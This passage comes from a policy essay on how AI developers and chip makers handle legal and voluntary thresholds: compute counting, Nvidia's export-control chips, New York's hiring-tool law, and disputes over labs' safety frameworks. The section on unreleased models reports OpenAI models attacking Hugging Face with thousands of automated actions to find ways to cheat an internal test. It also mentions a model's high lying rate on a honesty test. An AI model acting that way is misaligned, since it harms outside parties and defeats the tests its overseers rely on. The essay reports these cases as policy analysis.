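Erben and colleagues would count much less. Under their test, computing counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or produces material that depends on that model's current state. The teacher's training does not count. The computing the teacher does during distillation counts if the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, but not if the student learns from text the teacher has written, because the same text could train any other model. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this fits poorly with the AI Act's preamble, which counts the generation of synthetic data. Generating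 such data can take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as pre-training, according to Epoch AI.

Counting the teacher's whole training run toward each student's total could bring harmless models under regulation. A company might distil one large model into twenty small ones, including one that only corrects spelling. Pistillo and Villalobos propose two repairs. One would regulate every student whose teacher is above the threshold, including the spelling model. The other would divide the threshold by ten for reused models, which in the EU would mean 10^24 FLOP. If distillation actually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 2.5, a student at that level is only about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the normal threshold. Both repairs would cover many models that pose no special danger, but counting only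 the student's own run would miss some that do.

The problem is hardest when the developer never releases the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" model used only to train smaller models for sale. EU legal duties could then apply only to the student, while the American state laws could cover only the teacher.

### Growing a trained model

Model expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a finished model and then training the larger result. Because part of the model has already been trained, it reaches a given performance sooner than one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos collected examples with savings of 20 to 76 percent. The highest figure came from an image classifier, and the best result for a language model was about 60 percent. All the language models were tiny by current standards, so the savings for a frontier model could be quite different.

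A cumulative count includes both the original training and the expansion, so a developer can't lower it just by splitting the work in two. But expansion can take less compute in total than training from scratch. If a model would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP from scratch and expansion saves 60 percent, the counted total is 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a special threshold of 5 × 10^24 for expanded models, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

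A special rule for expanded models would treat one kind of efficiency differently from all the others. Better training data can save as much compute as expansion does, and nobody proposes a separate threshold for models trained on good data. The rule would also give developers a reason to switch techniques, or to argue over whether they had expanded a model or merely continued training it. The Commission could avoid that argument by using its power to lower the general threshold as methods improve.

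### More computing for each answer

Running a trained model is called inference, and a developer can get better answers by using more compute for it. The model can reason for longer, or produce many answers from which a program picks the best. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute per request can replace a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

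Those figures come from an analysis published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Ruiloba Portilla repeated the exercise in August 2026 with newer models. To reach the same score on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about a tenth of the compute used 1.6 million tokens where the larger ones used 111,300. That is about 14 times as many. (Ruiloba Portilla gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be 25 times, but the token counts imply the lower figure.)

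Extra inference can make up for less training only up to a point. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train as the smaller gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming. On an easier test of using software tools, the smaller model gained more. Extra inference therefore seems to be the weakest substitute for training on hard tasks, which presumably worry legislators most.

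Ansari (2026) is more pessimistic about the thresholds. *Beyond Training* suggests that, with enough inference, a capability that normally needs 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi also expects models below a threshold to match frontier models by using more inference. Ruiloba Portilla's data support the idea that more inference can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute on some tests. If the same rate held, a hundredfold cut would need about 200 times as many tokens, and performance would often level off before that point.

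Compute thresholds are hard to write into law because training compute is fixed once, while whoever runs the model chooses the inference compute for each request. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used a thousand times the normal compute per answer would count as one trained with 10^26 FLOP. The same model would then be above the EU's threshold for a customer who pays for long reasoning and below it for everyone else. If the developer had published the weights, anyone could move the model above the threshold by running it on their own computers with more inference compute. Ansari would instead attach some duties to running models, which at least places those duties on whoever chooses the inference compute.

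Cost also discourages this route. A smaller training run saves money once, but the extra inference costs money with every answer. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore think this route may be a poor way to avoid a threshold for any product with many users.

GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* separates this from inference during training, where the effects on thresholds are less clear. A developer can let a model work for a long time on hard problems, keep the best answers and train the next model to produce them quickly. Customers then benefit without paying for the long reasoning. In the EU, the computing used to produce those answers should count as synthetic data generation. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance had been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. That makes the method much cheaper,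 but price data don't show how much developers rely on it.

### Several models behind one interface

All of these techniques put more capability into a single model. A developer could also replace one broad model with several narrower ones, much as banking groups separated deposits from commercial loans. The customer would see one chat window, and a program called a router would send legal questions to one model and coding questions to another. If each model stayed below the threshold, the service might still be about as capable as a single model above it.

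An early result made this look promising. In Mixture-of-Agents, a 2024 method, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and write improved ones. A group of openly published models using this method scored 65.1 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another model judges the answers, compared with 57.5 percent for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. Chen (2026) recounts in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that other researchers soon found that combining several answers from the single best model often worked better than mixing different models. Much of the benefit apparently came from having more answers to work with.

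Chen's own contribution is a limit on what a router can achieve. A router only picks among the answers its models give, so it must fail whenever all of them are wrong:

highest possible accuracy = 1 − share of questions that every model gets wrong

On a mixture of well-known tests, 3.3 percent of the questions had no correct answer from any of 15 recent models. A perfect router would therefore have scored 96.7 percent, compared with 92.3 for the best single model. On a harder test, the figures were 97 and 85 percent. But actual routers achieved almost none of this gain. On held-out questions, the best router Chen trained scored 90.6 percent, compared with 90.1 for the best single model. When Chen gave a language model a description of each candidate's strengths and asked it to choose, it picked the overall best model every time. The limit on a perfect router's score does not apply to Mixture-of-Agents,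 which writes new answers, but the same experiments give little reason to expect large gains there.

Commercial routers have done no better. Wang, White and colleagues, who work for the AI company Fastino Labs, tested six of them in 14 settings for *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026). None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models, with the odds set so that the cost was the same, and one fell more than ten percentage points short. The researchers also looked for specialisation among 26 models. A statistical model that gave each AI model a single ability score predicted the results nearly as well as one that allowed for eight kinds of specialised ability. If models differ mainly in general ability, sending each question to a specialised model gains little.

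Other researchers report better results. *Breaking the Tie* (2026) describes a router that chooses among five models and beat the best of them, which averaged 78.8 percent across seven tests. In *Scalable Prompt Routing via Fine-Grained Latent Task Discovery* (2026), none of the eleven models was best at everything, and a router that first sorted questions into detailed task types did better than other routers on most tests. Even in that study, older routing methods had difficulty beating strong individual models.

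None of these experiments quite tests the legal strategy. They combine general-purpose models, whereas a developer trying to stay under a threshold would deliberately train narrow ones. Wang and colleagues accept that more specialised models could change their result. The closest evidence concerns single tasks. Erben and colleagues cite work in which a 1.3-billion-parameter model improved from 45 to 68 percent on school mathematics problems after fine-tuning that added about 2 percent to its training compute. Models had once needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 percent on that test. But small models of this kind seem unable to reason across different fields.

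Splitting therefore looks most practical for a service whose tasks are easy to separate, such as translation and image captioning. It looks much less practical when one request mixes fields, such as checking a contract and then calculating what its penalty clauses would cost.

### One model, several models or a system

The EU and the American states count compute for each model, so the count depends on where one model ends and another begins. Many large models contain internal "experts", only some of which are active for each token. Developers normally train the experts and their router together as one set of weights, and nobody disputes that this is a single model. Separately trained models behind a router look like several models, and techniques for joining finished models fall in between.

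Suppose a developer trains a shared base with 4 × 10^24 FLOP and makes four specialists from it, using another 2 × 10^24 for each, for a total of 1.2 × 10^25. The table shows the results under the counting rules that Erben and colleagues recommend, and the result if a law treated the four specialists as one family.

| What the developer does with the specialists | Compute counted | Above the EU's 10^25? |
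|---|---|---|
| Keeps them separate behind a router | 6 × 10^24 for each | No |
| Averages their weights into one model | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Joins them as experts in one model | 6 × 10^24, the largest part | No |
| Offers them under a law that counts families | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

Erben and colleagues would not add up the training compute of models behind a router, because they argue that a router seldom creates abilities that none of its models has. Chen's results mostly support this argument, at least for today's routers. Erben and colleagues' rule for experts joined into a single model is more lenient, and would count ten models of 10^25 FLOP each as 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. They admit that a developer could use this rule to hide compute, and say regulators should reconsider it if anyone does. The Commission has not adopted either rule, and a regulator could reasonably count all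 the training compute that went into a joined model.

Splitting the model would still leave the developer with some duties under the AI Act. Each specialist in the example could write and answer questions on many subjects, so it would probably remain a general-purpose model with the ordinary duties. The chat service as a whole would be an AI system, but the Act's heavy duties for systems depend mainly on a system's purpose, and "answering questions" is not on the high-risk list. The developer would therefore avoid the systemic-risk duties. The Commission could try to impose them by designating one of the specialists despite its low compute, but it would have to explain why that model poses a risk that comes from all four.

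Casper and colleagues suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models instead of individual models. They had near-identical models in mind. A rule for families would also have to define a family. If the definition were models that share a base model, a developer could avoid the rule by training each specialized model from scratch.

### What staying below a threshold costs

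Training from scratch is expensive because each specialist has to learn language and general knowledge separately. In the example, it would raise the total from 1.2 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $100 million, so at the same rate the extra training would cost roughly $12 million. That is more than twenty times the highest estimate Yew and colleagues cite for making a product comply with the AI Act, though the duties for systemic-risk models may well cost more than that estimate.

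The developer would also have to maintain four models, and the router would sometimes choose the wrong one. Changing models in the middle of a conversation also costs money, since the new model has to process everything said so far. Customers pay for a model that handles whatever they ask without their having to sort the work first, so a company that gave this up to avoid some evaluations and reports would lose much of what it sells.

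Developers give up less by adopting the other techniques, because they use them anyway. Distillation produces models that are faster and cheaper to run, which is why Meta distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that models had been shrinking by about 40 percent a year relative to the size that makes the best use of their training compute, a sign that developers want cheap inference. Companies sell routers as a way to cut bills. A distilled model just under 10^25 FLOP is therefore weak evidence that its developer was thinking about the law. But it may still be as capable as a model the law was meant to cover, so lawmakers have a problem even if no developer is trying to avoid the law.

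Efficiency gains do not necessarily take a developer below a threshold because, according to Erben and colleagues, companies have tended to use them to train larger models rather than to reduce total compute. A company competing for first place that learns to do the same work with 60 percent less compute will probably still use its full budget to train a better model, which leaves it as far above the threshold as before. Efficiency techniques matter more for companies slightly behind the leaders, whose planned models are already close to the threshold and who might be content to match last year's best model at a lower cost.

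## The record so far: what AI and chip companies have done near legal lines

AI chip makers have faced numerical limits for longer than AI developers have, and their response is much better documented. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it has usually refused to grant one. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, had billions of dollars a year at stake.

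### Nvidia's chips for China

The 2022 rule joined two conditions with "and". A chip needed a licence if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The score is

processing score = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia kept the processor unchanged, slowed the links to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did much the same to the newer H100, which has a score of 15,824 and 900 GB/s links. The Chinese version, the H800, had the same score but 400 GB/s links. Nvidia avoided meeting whichever of the two conditions was easier to avoid, as the banks did when they gave up demand deposits.

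Officials had reason to care about the links because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together, and slow links leave processors waiting for data. But the cut in link speed did not stop Chinese companies from training strong models. According to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*, Nvidia could sell the H800 for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on Nvidia chips made for China. The institute was arguing for tighter controls, but DeepSeek has also said it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

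Nvidia said openly in November 2022 that the A800 met the government's test for reduced export control and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. No other explanation for the change is plausible, since no customer prefers slower links. Nvidia also kept selling the A100 and H100 elsewhere, so the altered and unaltered products can be compared, as with Renault's two versions of the Twizy.

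In October 2023 the government dropped its limit on communication speed and restricted computing performance instead, as Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported. Any chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slow its links. To stop companies from replacing one large processor with several small ones, the rule also used performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Controls began at a density of 1.6 for chips with a score of at least 2,400, and at 3.2 for chips with a score of at least 1,600.

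Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) described the change as a message to chip companies not to develop high-performance chips for China, because the rules would be updated to cover them. Nvidia still developed another chip for China, the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 2,368, 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 2.9, below the limit of 3.2 for chips with that score.

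Nvidia improved the features that the new rule did not limit. The H20's links returned to 900 GB/s, and it reads its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100's 3,350. When a model answers a user, the chip spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory, so the H20, with a seventh of the H100's processing score, could still be very good at running models, though poor at training them. Running models well mattered more as developers began to get better answers through longer reasoning.

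| Date | Limit | Chip | Its values |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Score of 4,800 and links of 600 GB/s | A800 | 4,992 and 400 GB/s |
| October 2022 | The same | H800 | 15,824 and 400 GB/s |
| October 2023 | Score of 2,400 with density of 1.6, or 1,600 with density of 3.2 | H20 | 2,368 with density of 2.9 |
| April 2025 | The H20's own memory or link speed | H20 | 4,000 GB/s memory, 900 GB/s links |
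| January 2026 | Easier review below a score of 21,000 and memory speed of 6,500 GB/s | H200 | 15,824 and 4,800 GB/s |

Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit, she would control the new chip the next day. Nvidia's H20 chip lasted well over a year before the government restricted it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory or link speed, so the H20's own specifications now defined which chips were controlled. Nvidia warned investors to expect charges of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell.

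In August 2025 the government approved sales of the previously banned H20 in exchange for 15 percent of the proceeds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), which notes that federal law prohibits the export agency from charging fees for licences. Whatever its legality, a 15 percent charge is a much smaller notch than a ban, so it gives a company much less reason to design another chip.

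The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) went further by replacing the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips below the two limits in the last row of the table. These include the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory. AMD's MI325X has a score of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit of 21,000. Officials fitted the limit to the chip, rather than AMD redesigning the chip to fit the limit. AMD was selling it long before the limit existed, and the bureau named it as an example of what it meant to include.

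A maker would find it hard to design a new chip to fit that limit. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, and a company may ship China at most half as many as it ships to American customers. A chip made only for China, like the A800 or the H20, would fail both tests.

The US government also lists particular Chinese companies that American firms may not freely supply, and the Congressional Research Service describes some of them restructuring to get around this. Huawei sold its Honor phone business in November 2020, which left Honor free to buy parts that Huawei could not. That sale was lawful avoidance, or perhaps avoision. Huawei also engaged in evasion by using shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced chip components, which the Institute for Progress calls a direct violation of the controls.

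A Chinese company can also rent computing time on a controlled chip in another country without importing the chip, which is a form of repackaging. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports growing interest in Congress in restricting such access. The January 2026 rule already requires exporters to list certain remote users.

### New York City's hiring tools

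The limits on chips are public numbers that anyone can check against a specification sheet. Whether New York City's Local Law 144 applies depends on how much an employer relies on software. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of an algorithm for bias. Employers who use an "automated employment decision tool" must have it audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

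A tool falls under the law only if the employer uses its output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean relying on the output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a person's judgement.

The law applies if an employer gives a software score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and a written test 25 percent. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer applies, although the software is the same and the employer would probably reject most of the same people. Giving all three equal weight would also take the employer outside the law. Many employers have no written weights and can describe the score as something their recruiters take into account. This is close to the "human veneer"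 that Yew and colleagues predict for the EU's AI Act, except that the recruiter may already have been part of the process.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. An employer that posted nothing might not use such software, might have decided that its software does not "substantially assist" anyone, or might be breaking the law. An outsider cannot tell which, and the paper's title refers to this uncertainty. *Null Compliance* documents no case of an employer changing its hiring process to get out of the definition.

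Officials have had trouble too. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the city's consumer protection department had found one possible breach, while the state's auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular difficulty when employers disclosed no use of AI and posted no audit, according to the Comptroller's statement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished.

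Those 17 possible breaches suggest evasion or neglect more than clever use of the definition. An employer that expects nobody to check has little reason to reweight its criteria to fall outside it. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations. If enforcement improves, more employers will have a reason to read the definition closely.

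### GPT-4.1 and the "current" frontier

AI developers also decide for themselves whether many of their own rules apply. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, the report on testing and risks that it had usually published with a major model. The company said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The relevant definitions were in OpenAI's voluntary promises, since no statute required a card at the time. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began that August, and California's law took effect in January 2026.

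One of these was the commitments that OpenAI and other companies made at the White House in July 2023. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* limits them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", but does not specify the date that "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, when the examples of the frontier included GPT-4, then the commitments covered GPT-4.1. If the frontier moves with every release, they probably did not, since stronger reasoning models from OpenAI and Google were already on sale. The version that other companies signed two months later, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a model with the most advanced one from the same company, so a rival's progress would not release a company from its commitments.

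For *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, CyberScoop asked OpenAI about its policy, and a spokesperson pointed to the July 2023 wording and to the company's policy on severe risks. That policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers any deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a danger threshold that an earlier safeguards report does not address. GPT-4.1 may well not have met that condition.

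The main objection was about how people would use the model. OpenAI presented GPT-4.1 as an improvement on GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, so many customers were likely to switch. SplxAI, a company that sells safety testing, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and found GPT-4.1 three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse. Part of the gap came from using instructions written for GPT-4o. SplxAI got better results with instructions it wrote from scratch, but writing them took four to five hours, more time than many customers would spend.

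A month after the launch, OpenAI put GPT-4.1 into ChatGPT and published some of its safety scores on a new website. These included a weak score of 0.23 on an academic test of how well the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). The label "not frontier" therefore delayed some results and replaced a full report with a list of scores. OpenAI may have sincerely judged that the model added little risk, wanted to save staff time, or both. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that OpenAI should at least be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment.

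### "Experimental" releases and version names

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 under the label "experimental" and without a model card, Google's term for a system card. The company had joined the same White House commitments, which include publishing reports on significant new public releases. Google said that an experimental release was a limited way to collect feedback, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But within days it had opened the model to free users of its app, which made the release hard to describe as limited. Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

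The most likely alternative explanation is competition. A company that wants to release a model quickly, before finishing the paperwork, will find the word "experimental" useful whether or not any rule mentions it. Google has also long used such labels for ordinary software. The delay was short and no statute applied, so this is weak evidence about how Google would treat a legal line.

In February 2026, a dispute arose over a version name after Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its safety framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Google first said the update ran on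 Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and then added that it had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think was already running on the new model. This is plausible but unproven, because longer reasoning can raise scores a great deal by itself, and an earlier version of Deep Think had already reached about 45 percent. Google's promise to run new evaluations depended on performance, so a jump of that size should have triggered them whichever model Deep Think was using.

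Gallagher's other example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which promised in August 2025 not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49 percent of the time. xAI took the first model out of the category by describing it as a coding model. The second looks as if it was built to fall just under the limit, as the 17.9-inch arrows were, but one score proves little. It could be a coincidence, and xAI has published nothing to show that it trained the model until the score fell below 50.

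Gallagher's examples come from the findings of the Midas Project, an advocacy group that presses companies to keep their safety promises, so they are cases the group considers failures. A list of releases that companies did hold back or retest would better show how common failures are.

### Meta's European licence

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which can take in images as well as text, in the EU, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. In the terms for Llama 3.2, released that September, Meta withheld the rights to the multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. People in the EU could still use products that others had built on those models. Meta kept this restriction for Llama 4 in 2025, and it applied to the whole family because every Llama 4 model was multimodal.

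The AI Act's thresholds don't explain the restriction well. In the same month that it announced the restriction, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a text model, and let Europeans download it. Meta gave its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The larger multimodal model in Llama 3.2 had only 90 billion parameters. If Meta had been worried mainly about the compute threshold, it would have withheld the 405-billion-parameter model first.

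Data protection law fits the timing of Meta's licence restriction better. In June 2024, after a request from the Irish regulator, Meta had paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Some critics saw the restriction as a way to pressure European lawmakers, and the two explanations could both be true. Either way, Meta chose the easiest response available by changing the licence and leaving the model as it was.

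### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's law

The first public dispute under California's SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. The law requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a company's own definitions can have legal force. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, meaning that it might be able to automate serious attacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI violated California's new AI safety law by omitting a safeguard that the company's own framework requires for such models. OpenAI disputes the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

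The argument is about a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models with High cyber capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) before "large-scale internal deployment", with no other condition. The neighbouring risk column says that such a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the wording "ambiguous" and says the safeguards were always meant only for models with both abilities. In OpenAI's view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

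OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, which tells staff to begin with the plausible ways a harm could happen and lists a lack of autonomous capability as one argument that a misaligned model is safe. A model that cannot act alone for long may not need the same controls. But under the framework, that argument belongs in a safeguards report, which an internal advisory group reviews, and OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring at the time would not have been adequate for a report on internal use. The literal wording of the safeguards column also favours the critics. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

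OpenAI also treated uncertainty about cyberattacks and long-range autonomy in opposite ways. It had no definite evidence that the model reached the High threshold for cyberattacks, but applied the label because it could not rule this out. For long-range autonomy, it admitted that it had no robust test, relied on substitutes, and concluded that the model fell short. According to the same system card, US government testers saw the model still producing new results after tens of hours of work and more than 50 million tokens. That makes long-range autonomy harder to rule out, though it does not prove it in the framework's sense, which involves completing something like a cyberattack unaided.

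OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI may have deliberately avoided the safeguard, or it may have drafted the table badly and nobody noticed until a model met the condition. The wording dates from April 2025, months before the governor signed SB 53, so OpenAI cannot have written it with that law in mind.

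Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users GPT-5.3-Codex at once, but held back full access for outside software and created a vetted programme for security professionals. OpenAI did not stage access to avoid a legal duty. Under SB 53's definition of deployment, holding some customers back did not reduce its duties, and it published the system card on launch day anyway. The simplest explanation is the one OpenAI gave, that automated use at scale was more dangerous.

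### Separate frameworks for the law

A law that holds companies to their own documents gives them a reason to choose which document it covers. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, separate from its older and more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the new document as much thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding measures for each tier. This is a form of splitting, because it leaves the company's more demanding commitments outside the law.

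OpenAI took a similar step in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is now the company's official framework under California's law, while the Preparedness Framework remains a statement of the company's own approach. The new document describes its middle tier of cyber risk in nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework's High threshold. But in the new document OpenAI promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" and does not repeat the disputed requirement for large-scale internal deployment.

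The legal document is broader than the Preparedness Framework in two ways. It covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, as the law does, whereas the Preparedness Framework addresses thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also includes harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from the older framework. A company might reasonably want one document that uses the law's definitions, and might be willing to promise more in another that a court will not enforce, but the result is that the most specific promises are the hardest to enforce.

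Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said that its original version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting them could have forced a costly slowdown. According to Gallagher, Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. Anthropic had set this line itself, but the jump in cost at the line worked like a legal notch.

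### Unreleased models

Companies have the fewest public duties for models they have not released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. KQED reported that they included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, and that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. The models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal test.

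California's law covers internal use, but it defines a reportable incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires that a death, injury or catastrophe has happened. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An attack that injures nobody counts only if it meets that test, so whether it is reportable could be disputed even when another company is the victim.

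Nothing suggests that OpenAI kept the stronger model unreleased because of the law. Developers test models for weeks or months before launch, and OpenAI disclosed the attack. After the incident, some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI next put one of its own models in a more demanding category, despite the pressure that Karnofsky described. In August it said that Astra, another unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work until it could install stronger security. OpenAI may have chosen the stricter category out of caution, or because a month of bad publicity had made the opposite choice look worse.

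### Models near the compute lines

In none of these episodes did a developer train a model with less compute to stay below a legal threshold. That would be the closest parallel to the H20, and a cluster of models just below 10^25 FLOP would be a sign of it. No published study appears to have tested for such a cluster.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts the number of publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 in April 2025, including two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. They project the total compute that developers will use and divide it among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. They mention that regulation could discourage companies from releasing models above a threshold, but they do not estimate this effect.

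Since the forecast is based on a pattern from years before the EU's duties applied, it could in principle serve as the smooth curve that a bunching study needs, but its range of 103 to 306 models is far too wide to reveal a few dozen kept just below the line. The underlying database also includes only models that are widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or the best at something. As frontier models use more compute, a model just below 10^25 FLOP is less likely to qualify, so a real cluster could form there without appearing in the data.

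A few developers publish enough information to calculate the compute directly. The table uses the formula of six operations per parameter per token, counting only the parameters active for each token.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
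| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 |

The closest model below the EU's line used less than two-thirds of the compute the line allows, so none of the five sits just under a legal limit as the H20 does. The sample is small, and all five models come from companies that publish their weights, so it is weak evidence about the closed models that make up most of the frontier. DeepSeek also had a reason to use less compute regardless of the EU's line, because American export rules limited the chips it could buy.

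The two Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025 outwardly resemble the predicted case of public students with a private teacher. Meta distilled them from Behemoth, which it kept private. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, and training it on 30 trillion tokens would have taken about 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold, while the students were below it. Meta said Behemoth was still in training. The threshold is an unlikely reason for keeping it private, since the EU's duties had not yet begun and the licence withheld the students from European developers anyway.

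Developers sometimes reduce training compute for reasons unrelated to the law. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI was getting better returns from further training on a smaller model. If a legal threshold had fallen between the two totals, someone who saw only those totals could easily have attributed the reduction to the law.

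Some thresholds were withdrawn too soon, or are too new, to show whether developers change their models in response. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have controlled exports of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the Congressional Research Service. The government withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. California's threshold has applied only since January 2026, and a developer that changed a training plan because of it may not have released the resulting model yet. So far, no public document shows an AI developer limiting training compute to stay under a legal threshold, whereas Ford's filing stated the purpose of its rear seat.

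## Proposed remedies: definitions that are harder to design around

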